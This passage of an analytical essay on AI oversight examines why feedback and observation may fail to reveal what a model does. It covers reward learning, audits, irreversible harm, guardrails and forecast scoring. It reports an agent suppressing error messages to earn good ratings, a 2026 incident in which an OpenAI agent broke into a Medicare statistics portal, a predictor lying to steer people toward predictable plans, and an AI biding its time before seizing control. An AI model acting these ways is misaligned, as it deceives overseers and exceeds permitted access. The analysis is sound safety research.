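Their other main result describes a problem that is harder to solve by waiting. Even if developers have unlimited ratings and know exactly what the person believes when she sees any given log, the ratings may not be enough to work out what she values. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so developers can learn from her ratings only the average value of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

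Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that error messages were on, and her ratings imply that a successful log is worth 10 to her on average. She might value success at 10 whether the messages were on or off. But her ratings would be the same if she valued success at 0 with the messages on and 100 with them off, because 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 is also 10. An agent trained on the second set of values would switch off error messages whenever it could. More ratings can't rule this out, because she would give the same answer under either set of values to every question that developers could ask her about logs.

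In general, if the matrix **B** contains her beliefs about what happened given each thing she might see, her ratings depend on *G* only through the product **B***G*. Developers can add any *G*′ for which **B***G*′ = 0 without changing her ratings, provided that some reward function could produce *G* + *G*′. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the general term "partial identifiability" for cases like this, where several rewards fit the feedback equally well.

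Sometimes the ratings are enough to work out what the person values, as in the example with the silent log. Lang and colleagues also ran four small simulations in which ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that took account of what the person couldn't see found it in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. These are toy problems with a simulated rater, and they concern learning what people want rather than whether a model reports the facts. But the mathematical point applies to facts too. If two situations produce the same observations, no amount of feedback based on those observations can teach a model to tell people which one it is in.

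In the later paper *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) identify a condition under which the gap closes. They describe events by their features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, and assume that a person gives each feature the same value wherever it occurs. In a well-known early experiment, people watching a video gave good ratings to a simulated hand that was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand was holding it. Developers who know what the raters believed can attribute the good ratings to grasping the ball.

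The ratings then determine all of a person's values if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of her beliefs about the things she sees. She never has to catch a suppressed error in a successful installation if her ratings of other tasks reveal what she thinks of suppressed errors. But if a feature never enters her beliefs about anything she sees, it never affects a rating, so the ratings can't reveal how much she cares about it. Lang and Forré also acknowledge that developers don't have a complete list of the features that people care about, let alone an exact model of those people's beliefs.

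Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, instead try to make the unseen part visible by training a second model, the monitor, to read the full record of an agent's actions and point out deception. They penalize the agent when a separate checker confirms the accusation. This greatly reduced deception in their tests on small language models. It is a good remedy when the record contains evidence that people have no time to read, but the monitor can't find anything that was never recorded.

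### What samples can reveal

Even if people can't observe every fact, an optimist can still argue that they observe enough instances of every kind. People can often learn from a sample what they can't learn from a single case. A drug trial can't identify which heart attacks the drug caused. But if 300 of 10,000 people on the drug have one, against 200 of 10,000 on a placebo, the drug probably caused about 100. The factory's ten cancers would also be easy to spot if they all occurred among 200 workers who would normally have one case between them, as long as somebody thought to count those workers separately.

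People can estimate how many things they have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and checking what share of the next catch is marked. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for faults in a computer system. Suppose one audit finds 30 faults and a second, independent audit finds 20, of which 12 were also in the first. The second audit found 12 of the first audit's 30 faults, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the faults, there are about 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The two audits found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different faults between them, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

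This estimate needs only two incomplete lists, and it is the best reply to the worry that people can never know what they have missed. But it is reliable only if the audits are independent and all faults are about equally easy to find. Suppose that both audits rely on the system's logs, and that another 40 faults are never logged. The audits still find 30 and 20 faults with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 50, but there are 90 faults and nobody has seen 52 of them. The estimate would also be 50 if there were 400 unlogged faults.

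The estimate can be badly wrong even when both audits can find every kind of fault. Suppose there are 100 faults, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard. The first audit finds 80% of the easy ones and 17.5% of the hard ones, and the second finds 60% and 10%. On average they again find 30 and 20 faults, but about 11 are the same, because both audits tend to find the easy ones. The estimate is then about 55, little more than half the true number.

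Auditors can test for blind spots by using checks that work in different ways. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a jammed wind gauge that always reads "no wind", which developers can expose by comparing it with a different weather station. Two gauges of the same design that freeze at the same temperature would give the same wrong reading. Auditors checking on the diamond would therefore do much better with a camera and a jeweller than with two cameras.

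Auditors can also plant faults and see how many the audits catch. If they plant ten faults that leave no log entry and the audits find none of them, the estimate of 50 is unreliable. But auditors can plant only the kinds of fault they can think of, and the SmartVault's search may select a plan with a kind of flaw that no one has thought of.

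## Facts that surface only after irreversible harm

A fact can leave clear evidence that people find too late. Premise 2 of the hopeful argument is that people observe what matters while they can still act on it. The SmartVault's owner learned about the glass a month after the theft, when she could still call the police and retrain the reporter. If the vault had held a dangerous virus instead of a diamond, she might have learned of the theft from an epidemic. The epidemic would have given developers an accurate label for the model's claim, but only after people had died.

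No correction or retraining can undo irreversible harm, but people can often still learn from it. A hospital can't bring back a patient who died because an AI system misread a scan, but it can retrain the system before the next patient arrives. So premise 2 depends on how much people can lose before a correction takes effect, and on whether anyone is left to make it.

### How much a delay exposes

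In 2021 Christiano described the low-stakes setting more formally. An AI system makes a sequence of *T* decisions. Let ρ be the largest loss that any one decision can cause, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. Let *k* be the lag in feedback, so that developers can train the system on everything up to decision *t* before it makes decision *t* + *k*. Christiano aims for a total loss of order ρ*k*√*T* compared with a system that does what people want.

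The product ρ*k* is roughly how much a badly behaved system can destroy before retraining changes its behaviour. If one decision can destroy a millionth of everything at stake, a lag of 1,000 decisions puts a thousandth of it at risk, and a lag of a million puts all of it at risk. If one decision can destroy everything, the bound is worthless even with a lag of one decision.

The other factor, √*T*, reflects learning. When the number of decisions quadruples, the bound on total loss only doubles, so the bound on average loss per decision halves. A system may do badly at first in a new kind of situation, but it adapts as developers keep retraining it. Theorists can prove bounds like this for simple learning problems, but Christiano had only informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

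Because *k* counts decisions, a week's delay is a lag of seven for a system that makes one decision a day, but about 600 million for one that makes a thousand a second. Giving a faster system the same protection requires either quicker feedback or decisions that matter much less.

Christiano proposed this setting to isolate one part of the alignment problem and did not claim that it describes the world. He assumed that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or seize resources from people, which is a large part of what premise 2 is supposed to establish. He also acknowledged that nobody can calculate the true loss from some decisions, because they depend on facts about which people get no feedback for years. His fallback was that the system should do as well in expectation as a well-behaved one, given what can be known at the time. That is a sensible standard for a decision, but it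 uses somebody's estimate in place of the missing observation.

Low stakes also don't guarantee a good result. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, but where AI systems could still do enormous damage if people couldn't understand those steps. For example, an AI system might move a pension fund into worthless assets through ten thousand trades, each too small to worry anyone. Keeping ρ small limits the damage only if people eventually recognize the losses and correct their cause.

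### Learning when some mistakes are final

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption and studied agents guaranteed to become "asymptotically optimal" in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent eventually does as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached. An agent stuck in a pit can meet this standard by eventually doing as well as possible inside the pit.

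"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" proves that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behavior in any computable environment will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes that the agent can never secure near-maximal rewards forever. Under that assumption, every event will either happen or eventually move beyond the agent's power to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, an agent that avoids it must have lost the ability to cause it, which is a severe loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world.

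The main step is to show that the agent must keep trying every action. If it gives up on one, there is a possible world that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which one more try would bring maximal rewards forever. The agent is supposed to do well in that world too, so it can't give up. If each try has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. When ε is 1%, that is about 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

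One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he would never know. Real AI systems don't need a guarantee that covers every computable world, and an agent with sensible prior beliefs may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. But it then relies on untested beliefs. The theorem therefore counts against any plan to learn every fact by observing consequences, including by deliberately trying dangerous actions, but not against learning in general.

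An agent can also learn about danger from someone who already knows how to avoid it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied the same idea in a setting where a single round can bring catastrophe. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what he would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of all its payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round therefore has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe. The agent never observes its payoffs, because people can see whether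 a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

The agent has to generalize from the answers it gets. Let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action in situation *x*, and let μ(*x*, *a*) be the payoff for taking action *a* there. Plaut and colleagues assume that

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖.

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation *x*′ reduces the payoff by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

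Being able to ask a mentor for help is not enough in general to avoid catastrophe. If the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, then in the worst case it becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into more regions than the agent will ask about, and makes the safe action in each region unrelated to the safe action in the others, so the agent has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the agent makes so many that one almost certainly will.

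The result is much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of rules simple enough for an agent to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. The exact condition uses the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of a class's complexity. The algorithm mostly does what it predicts the mentor would do. It queries the mentor when it is considering an action that it has not seen the mentor take in a similar situation. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds with a query approaches zero, and so does the gap between the algorithm's total risk of catastrophe and the mentor's.

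They may do so very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the proven limit on the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), where *T* is now the number of rounds. Halving the limit takes about eight times as many rounds with one number, and about two million times as many with ten. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards in a world their actions permanently change. The agent's shortfall and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the time it spends there.

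So an agent doesn't have to cause a catastrophe to learn how to avoid one. But it learns this from the mentor, and it is guaranteed only to be nearly as safe as he is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a task if no mentor is almost always safe at it. In the earlier example of subtly flawed code, the engineer would have run the code himself, so copying him doesn't help.

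Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions because they are complex and unfamiliar, without recognizing the danger. No human guard would think of the SmartVault's elaborate way of replacing the diamond, so an agent that copied human guards would avoid it. The agent would also miss any good plan that was too elaborate for a guard to think of.

### Getting it right the first time

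Engineers can usually build something, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argues that if this process works for AI alignment, people will probably survive, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the ways it could fail. This argument is a good reason to study those failures, but it doesn't show that they are likely.

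Some of the failures he describes involve hidden problems, like the installation errors that the agent in Lang and colleagues' example learned to suppress. In others, people discover the problem too late. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it in a garage and shares the plans online. The generator works as promised when tested, so nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. By the time someone finds out that it can, the plans are everywhere. The AI would have answered correctly if anyone had asked.

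A warning may not help if checking it is dangerous. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making a strange powder. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another says that the process lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them. He could make some of the powder to find out, but he would be mixing possible explosives on the instructions of an AI he has no reason to trust.

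His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test could not have revealed its effects on the population, which emerged only after decades of large-scale use. There was an early warning, however. People already knew that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 several workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the additive. Their deaths showed that high doses were deadly, but people could still dispute whether the much lower doses that everyone else would breathe were harmful. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. An early failure can therefore come in time to prevent wider harm without settling whether wider use is safe.

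The disagreement is sharpest over AI systems capable of taking control from people. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, argued that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". In his view, people can safely experiment on systems too weak to kill everyone, but their methods must also work on the first system strong enough to do so, because no one would be left to try again if they failed.

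Christiano replied the same year that this combines two claims. He agreed that people must get the first critical try right but disagreed that they can't learn from earlier experiments and failures. Apollo 11 is a useful comparison. Its crew made the first moon landing, but earlier crews had tested the lander in Earth orbit and then flown it to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface.

Christiano is right that the first critical try need not be the first try. How much people can learn from earlier tries depends on how similar the last survivable failure is to the first unsurvivable one. Gravity was the same whether or not the astronauts intended to land, but an AI system that wants control and expects to be caught may behave well until it expects to succeed. Its good record would then be poor evidence of what it would do next. People will learn much more if capabilities grow gradually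 and systems make clumsy attempts before they can make competent ones. A sudden jump in capability would remove many of these intermediate steps, which is why Wentworth counts it among the ways that iterative design can fail.

### Forecasts that nobody is left to score

A model might still warn people by forecasting the disaster. But if the disaster would kill everyone, people can score the forecast only if the disaster didn't happen, which is the same flaw that scoring has for undiscovered tampering. A forecaster who states a probability *p* that AI will cause human extinction by 2050 has a Brier loss of *p*² if anyone is alive to score her in 2051, and no penalty otherwise, so she does best by saying 0. Likewise, if anyone survives to compare track records, people who dismissed the danger will have better ones than people who warned of it.

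In principle, developers could fix the incentive by penalizing her in advance as if the disaster had happened. If she gives extinction a probability of *p*, she receives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² today. If people survive, developers add 2*p* − 1, which reduces the penalty when *p* is below one half. Her total is (1 − *p*)² if humanity dies out and *p*² if it survives, which is the ordinary Brier loss. At *p* = 0.1, her penalty would be 0.81 now and would later fall by 0.80. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar bet with Yudkowsky in 2017. Caplan paid him $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030.

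Payment in advance gives an incentive only to a forecaster who understands the whole scheme and cares about it, and it doesn't create data. Developers who train a model on how events turned out will only have examples in which humanity survived, so the training will push the model's estimated probability of human extinction towards zero. Other scoring methods don't need an outcome, but they need another source of information.

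A related problem affects what people can infer from history. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the name "anthropic shadow" to the gap in the historical record left by catastrophes that nobody could have survived to study. If a catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 Earth-like planets, and intelligent life survives on only 50 of those 500, then 550 planets have observers. Only 50 of the 550, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. Observers who took 9% as the true rate would badly underestimate the danger, because the catastrophe struck half of the planets.

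Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that this makes ordinary estimates from the historical record biased. Much of the dispute is about whether survivors should treat their own survival as evidence. Suppose they are unsure whether the catastrophe strikes 50% of planets or 1%, and they find no sign of it in their own past. If they treat their survival as evidence, they should compare the probabilities that a planet escapes, which are 0.5 and 0.99, so the clean record favours the safer hypothesis by about two to one. If they instead take their survival for granted, they should compare the probabilities among planets with survivors, which are about 0.91 and 0.999. The record then provides almost no evidence, because survivors would probably have seen a clean record either way.

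The critics have a strong case for the first comparison. The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. He could not have noticed if they had hit him, but his survival is still evidence about whether they meant to kill him. Similarly, people have some reason to think that the dangers humanity has long lived with are not extremely high. This offers little reassurance about AI, though, because capable AI systems have existed for only a few years. The shadow also covers only events that remove the observers, so it doesn't hide smaller accidents, which are the optimist's best source of evidence about larger ones.

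### Near misses and the Medicare breach

Optimists can reply that serious accidents usually follow milder ones. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent safeguards all fail, and each fails once in 100 attempts. A million attempts would then produce about one disaster and 297 near misses in which exactly two safeguards failed. People could use the near misses to estimate the risk and improve the safeguards without ever suffering a disaster. Airlines and nuclear power stations collect reports of near misses for this reason.

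The calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If one stolen password opens all three locks, there may be no near misses before the disaster. The same is true if an AI system waits until it can defeat every safeguard at once.

An incident in 2026 shows how long people can take to observe even a mild failure. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia).

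| Australian date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
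| Nine days after the email | The Prime Minister's office and other agencies have learned of the breach | 92 |

The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the portal did not hold individuals' private data, and that the agent had viewed non-public statistics and internal file names.

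Most of the delay came from how people handled the evidence. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then took another month to notify Services Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". Its email went to a public tip-off address, where nobody noticed it until the next day. Delays like these can be shortened. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary hearing that the company had begun monitoring models in real time during tests. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this monitoring is why OpenAI could tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

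The breach also might never have come to light without a deliberate search. Kwon agreed at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The evidence was in OpenAI's own records, which it could have kept private. The search for other incidents was costing more than US$500,000 a day and involved about 50 petabytes of data. Smaller developers may not be able to afford that, and any developer that would rather not know has little reason to look. In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of AI-related cyber risks. Officials are to consider deadlines for reporting such incidents, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations set no reporting rule or start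 date.

If only one in a thousand of the runs OpenAI reviewed took place between the breach and its discovery, the lag in Christiano's terms, *k*, was in the millions. The result was tolerable because this agent did little damage. Bigger thefts are often easier to notice, but if an agent had copied and published medical records, finding out even a day later would have been too late to protect the patients' privacy.

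The case does support the optimist in one respect, since people now have many mild examples of break-ins by AI agents to learn from before a severe one. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. These failures happened before the agents could do something catastrophic, and they have led OpenAI to change its monitoring and the Australian government to review its defences.

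Seeing mild cases of some harms doesn't establish that every kind of harm has a mild version, or that the mild version will show how bad the severe one could be. Small disease outbreaks, for example, can hide a threshold. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person will infect about ten people in total before it dies out. At 1.1, it can keep growing until people become immune or change their behaviour. Someone who had seen only the smaller outbreaks might expect the next one to be only slightly larger.

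An AI system that waited for a chance to take control would be even harder to learn about from incidents, because its record would look the same as a safe system's until it made an attempt. The agents that broke into websites show only that some AI systems act before they can do serious harm.

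## Claims about what would have happened

Suppose the SmartVault's model reports that a proposed change to the locks would let a thief in, so the owner cancels the change, and no theft follows. The model may have saved the diamond, or there may never have been any danger, and the owner can't learn which from anything she sees later. Any warning that people heed becomes a claim about an action nobody took, and Premise 3 of the hopeful argument is that observation settles even claims of this kind.

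The effect of an action is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), where *Y*(1) is what happens if people take the action and *Y*(0) is what happens if they don't. People only ever see one of these two outcomes. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Better instruments and longer waits can't supply the other outcome, because it never happens.

Randomised experiments avoid this problem for averages, as in the earlier drug trial example. But an average can hide effects on individuals. If a drug saves five patients in every hundred and kills five others, the death rate is the same as with a placebo. Many safety decisions also concern an action that people will take at most once, so there is no group to average over.

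### Warnings that people heed

At bail hearings, judges release some defendants and jail others. The court finds out whether the released defendants return for trial, but not whether the jailed ones would have. Data for training a model to predict who will fail to return therefore include outcomes only for the released defendants. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The same problem affects a guardrail model, which predicts whether an action proposed by another AI system would cause harm. The surrounding software blocks the action if the predicted risk is too high. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this use for Scientist AI, a system meant to predict without pursuing goals, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the system compares the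 predicted consequences with preset safety thresholds before allowing the installation. If the system blocks the patch, nobody learns whether it would have broken anything.

A guardrail that learned from outcomes could therefore correct its mistaken approvals but not its mistaken blocks. Letting some blocked patches through can make the data worse. Suppose the guardrail blocks 100 patches, and engineers overrule it on 20 that they know well. If all 20 work, a model trained on those outcomes may treat the guardrail as too strict. But the engineers chose those 20 because they had reasons to trust them, so the results are weak evidence about the other 80.

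Uncertainty about how the world works makes blocking more likely. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a forerunner of the Scientist AI guardrail, considers a set of theories that each predict the probability of harm. The highest prediction is an upper limit on the risk, provided that one of the theories is right. The 2025 proposal instead averages the predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simpler and fit the data better. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one gives a patch an 80% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none. The highest prediction is 80% and the average is 40%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold would block the patch under either method.

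That is a sensible decision, but installing the patch would have provided evidence about which theory was right. Unless such evidence comes from elsewhere, the theories will remain equally plausible, and the guardrail will block the next similar patch too.

The most detailed version of the guardrail comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It compares the probability of a harmful event *H* if the system releases an output with the probability if the system withholds it. The predicted increase in risk is

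logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold),

or zero if that is negative. Here *Q* is the model's probability and logit *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The system withholds the output if the increase reaches a threshold α. For instance, if releasing an output would raise the chance of harm from 0.5% to 1%, the increase is about 0.70, so a system with α = 0.5 would withhold it.

This is the right comparison for a decision because it ignores harm that would happen anyway. But it runs into Holland's problem, since the system can't both release the output and withhold it. We can observe an outcome for at most one of the two probabilities, and a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability of 1%. The formula also assumes that withholding is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where doing nothing carries its own risks need a separate analysis.

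### How an untested claim can steer a decision

The discussion so far has assumed that the guardrail is honest and that people only lack information. Scoring the guardrail on outcomes can also reward it for misleading them.

Suppose people must choose between two plans. A model knows that plan A would succeed with probability 0.05 and plan B with probability 0.6. People carry out whichever plan the model reports as more likely to succeed, then score its report about that plan with the Brier loss. They can't score its report about the other plan.

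| | Reported chance for A | Reported chance for B | Plan carried out | True chance of success | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 0.05 | 0.6 | B | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| False report about B | 0.05 | 0 | A | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

If the model is honest, people choose B and the model's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because even a perfect forecaster does fairly badly on an event close to a coin toss. If the model says that B can't succeed, people choose A and its expected loss falls to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The lie cuts people's chance of success from 60% to 5%, but nobody tests the claim about B because they don't try B. A model that did this repeatedly would build an excellent record, because plans it gave a 5% chance would succeed about 5% of the time.

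The Brier loss is strictly proper, but the proof compares different reports about a single event. In this example, the model's reports also determine which event people score, and the expected loss is lower for events whose outcomes are nearly certain. The reports change which plan people try without changing either plan's chance of success, unlike a forecast that changes the probability of the event it describes.

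A model could do this without anyone intending it to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several possible causes, including selection among competing models. If developers keep whichever model has the best record, they may favour one that steers people towards predictable plans. Training only on past decisions doesn't directly reward such steering, but Hudson warns that a model trained this way might still start steering people once deployed, if it knows that its predictions can influence events.

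*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar problem in markets. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's true chance is only 1/3. The company pays her according to how much she improves the forecast for the option it chooses. If she reports both chances honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because that forecast was already right. If she reports solar's chance honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she can expect a score of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

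In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if people rely on a single forecaster and always take the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that they take the action they would really prefer.

People can escape this result by rewarding good outcomes instead of accurate forecasts. A model that gets one point if the chosen plan succeeds will recommend B. Chen and colleagues show that people can elicit their preferred action this way for a broad class of preferences, without taking any actions at random. But people must then be able to specify the outcomes they want and recognise them when they occur. If the SmartVault's owner rewards a model whenever the footage shows a diamond, a perfect fake will also earn the reward. Hudson adds that an outcome might change what people want or their ability to report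 it honestly.

A model might also care which action people take for reasons unrelated to its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating human experts when the decision goes against their interests, so that they are indifferent between the options. In that setting, the decision doesn't affect the event the expert predicts. To do the same for an AI model, developers would also need some idea of what it wants, which may be one of the facts they are trying to find out.

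### Predicting without a stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues would instead train the model on a fixed set of past records, towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns given those records, so that the consequences of its answers don't influence its training. Developers could add later outcomes to the data for a future model, but would never use them to score the current one. The model therefore wouldn't improve its training score by steering people towards predictable actions.

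This removes the reward for lying about plan B, but it doesn't provide the missing observation, so the honest estimate for B is only as good as the past records. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. If developers later add outcomes from deployment, these will cover only the actions that the guardrail let through.

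To predict the results of untried actions, the design relies on the assumption that every future event follows the same causal mechanism as some past event. People often rely on similar assumptions. An engineer can be confident that a footbridge would collapse under a freight train, although nobody will ever drive one across it, because tests have shown how much weight its steel can bear. Many claims about what would happen are trustworthy for this reason and shouldn't be dismissed as unverifiable. But if a plan depends on something that nobody has tested in any setting, such as how a new virus spreads, the model has much less evidence for its prediction.

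The 2025 proposal would also have the model learn from simulations. One part would learn theories about how the world works, and another would practise answering questions about situations generated from those theories. Developers could then train the model on dangerous events that are rare in real data. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a system can find "false treasures", opportunities that exist only in the simulation. The proposal would address this by considering many theories instead of trusting one. The methods had so far been tried only on small theories about particular domains.

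Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Then the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. They argue that both are small, because the serious harms they consider would require a predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and training does not reward that pattern.

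The argument is plausible, but it depends mostly on its assumptions. Once *C* is given, the bound takes a few lines of algebra, but Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. They must also assume that many small risks, each acceptable to the guardrail, don't add up to a large one. The bound covers only the predictor's dangerous departures from the best estimate that the records support, so it doesn't help if the records support a bad estimate of what a blocked action would do.

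### The price of randomising

People can instead get some of the missing observations by occasionally taking an action they would normally reject. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision rule can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken.

Suppose people take action *a* with probability *d* and then divide the model's loss by *d*. If *L* is the expected loss for its report about *a*, that action contributes

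*d* × (*L*/*d*) = *L*

to its total expected loss. The probability cancels out, so the model expects the same total penalty as if people had tried every action and scored every report. It gains nothing by influencing which action they choose.

In the earlier example, suppose people take the plan with the higher reported chance 99% of the time and the other plan 1% of the time. An honest model has an expected total loss of 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. If the model instead lies that B can't succeed, its expected loss on B rises to 0.6, for a total of 0.6475, so lying no longer reduces its loss.

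But the incentive depends on a rare and enormous penalty. If the model gives B no chance, and people try it anyway and succeed, the ordinary Brier loss of 1 becomes 1/0.01 = 100. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the decision maker to large losses in the worst case. Hudson notes that small probabilities also slow learning, because a model needs an enormous amount of training data to see enough of the rare cases.

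Checking a guardrail this way can cause more serious harm. Suppose it blocks 10,000 actions and people let a random 1% of them through. They get 100 checks, but if 2% of the blocked actions would be catastrophic, they should also expect two catastrophes. Letting through only 0.1% would reduce the expected number of catastrophes to 0.2, but also the number of checks to ten. At either rate, they should expect one catastrophe for every 50 checks.

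Even 100 checks provide little information. There is about a 13% chance that none of the checked cases would turn out to be catastrophic, and people might then wrongly conclude that the guardrail had been overcautious. Even if the true rate were 3%, about one sample in twenty would contain no catastrophic cases.

Where mistakes do little harm, this can still be worth doing. A bank could let through some suspicious payments of a few pounds to find out how many are fraudulent. But nobody should release a possible pathogen because a random number generator selected it, and the test won't deter a model that predicts people will refuse to run it. For the test to work, people would have to commit in advance to an action they believe might be disastrous.

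Sometimes the missing observations already exist because people made different decisions. Lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed, so researchers can compare the results if cases are assigned roughly at random. Companies with different guardrail thresholds could compare records in the same way. This requires no new observations, but it provides no information about actions that every company would block.

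*Proxy Forecasting* instead proposes having experts forecast a proxy and then choosing an action without randomising. This works only if people observe the proxy whichever action they choose, and if the proxy tracks the outcome they care about. For example, a security reviewer's verdict on a software patch would be available even if nobody installed the patch. But a model trained to predict the verdict would learn to approve patches whose flaws the reviewer would miss, as an evaluation simulator does.

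### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's solution is to have at least two predictors compete. With two, each is scored on its own prediction loss minus its rival's, so any improvement in one's score worsens the other's by the same amount. An easily predictable plan reduces both losses equally and leaves the scores unchanged, which removes the incentive to steer people towards it.

In the example with plans A and B, suppose people choose the plan that receives the most favourable report from either predictor. If one predictor reports that B can't succeed while the other honestly gives it a 0.6 chance, people still choose B. The dishonest predictor has an expected loss of 0.6, against 0.24 for its rival, so it loses the competition by 0.36. If both report that B can't succeed, people choose A and the predictors tie, but either could win by telling the truth about B. Exaggerating A's chances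 doesn't work either, because people would try A and score the exaggeration.

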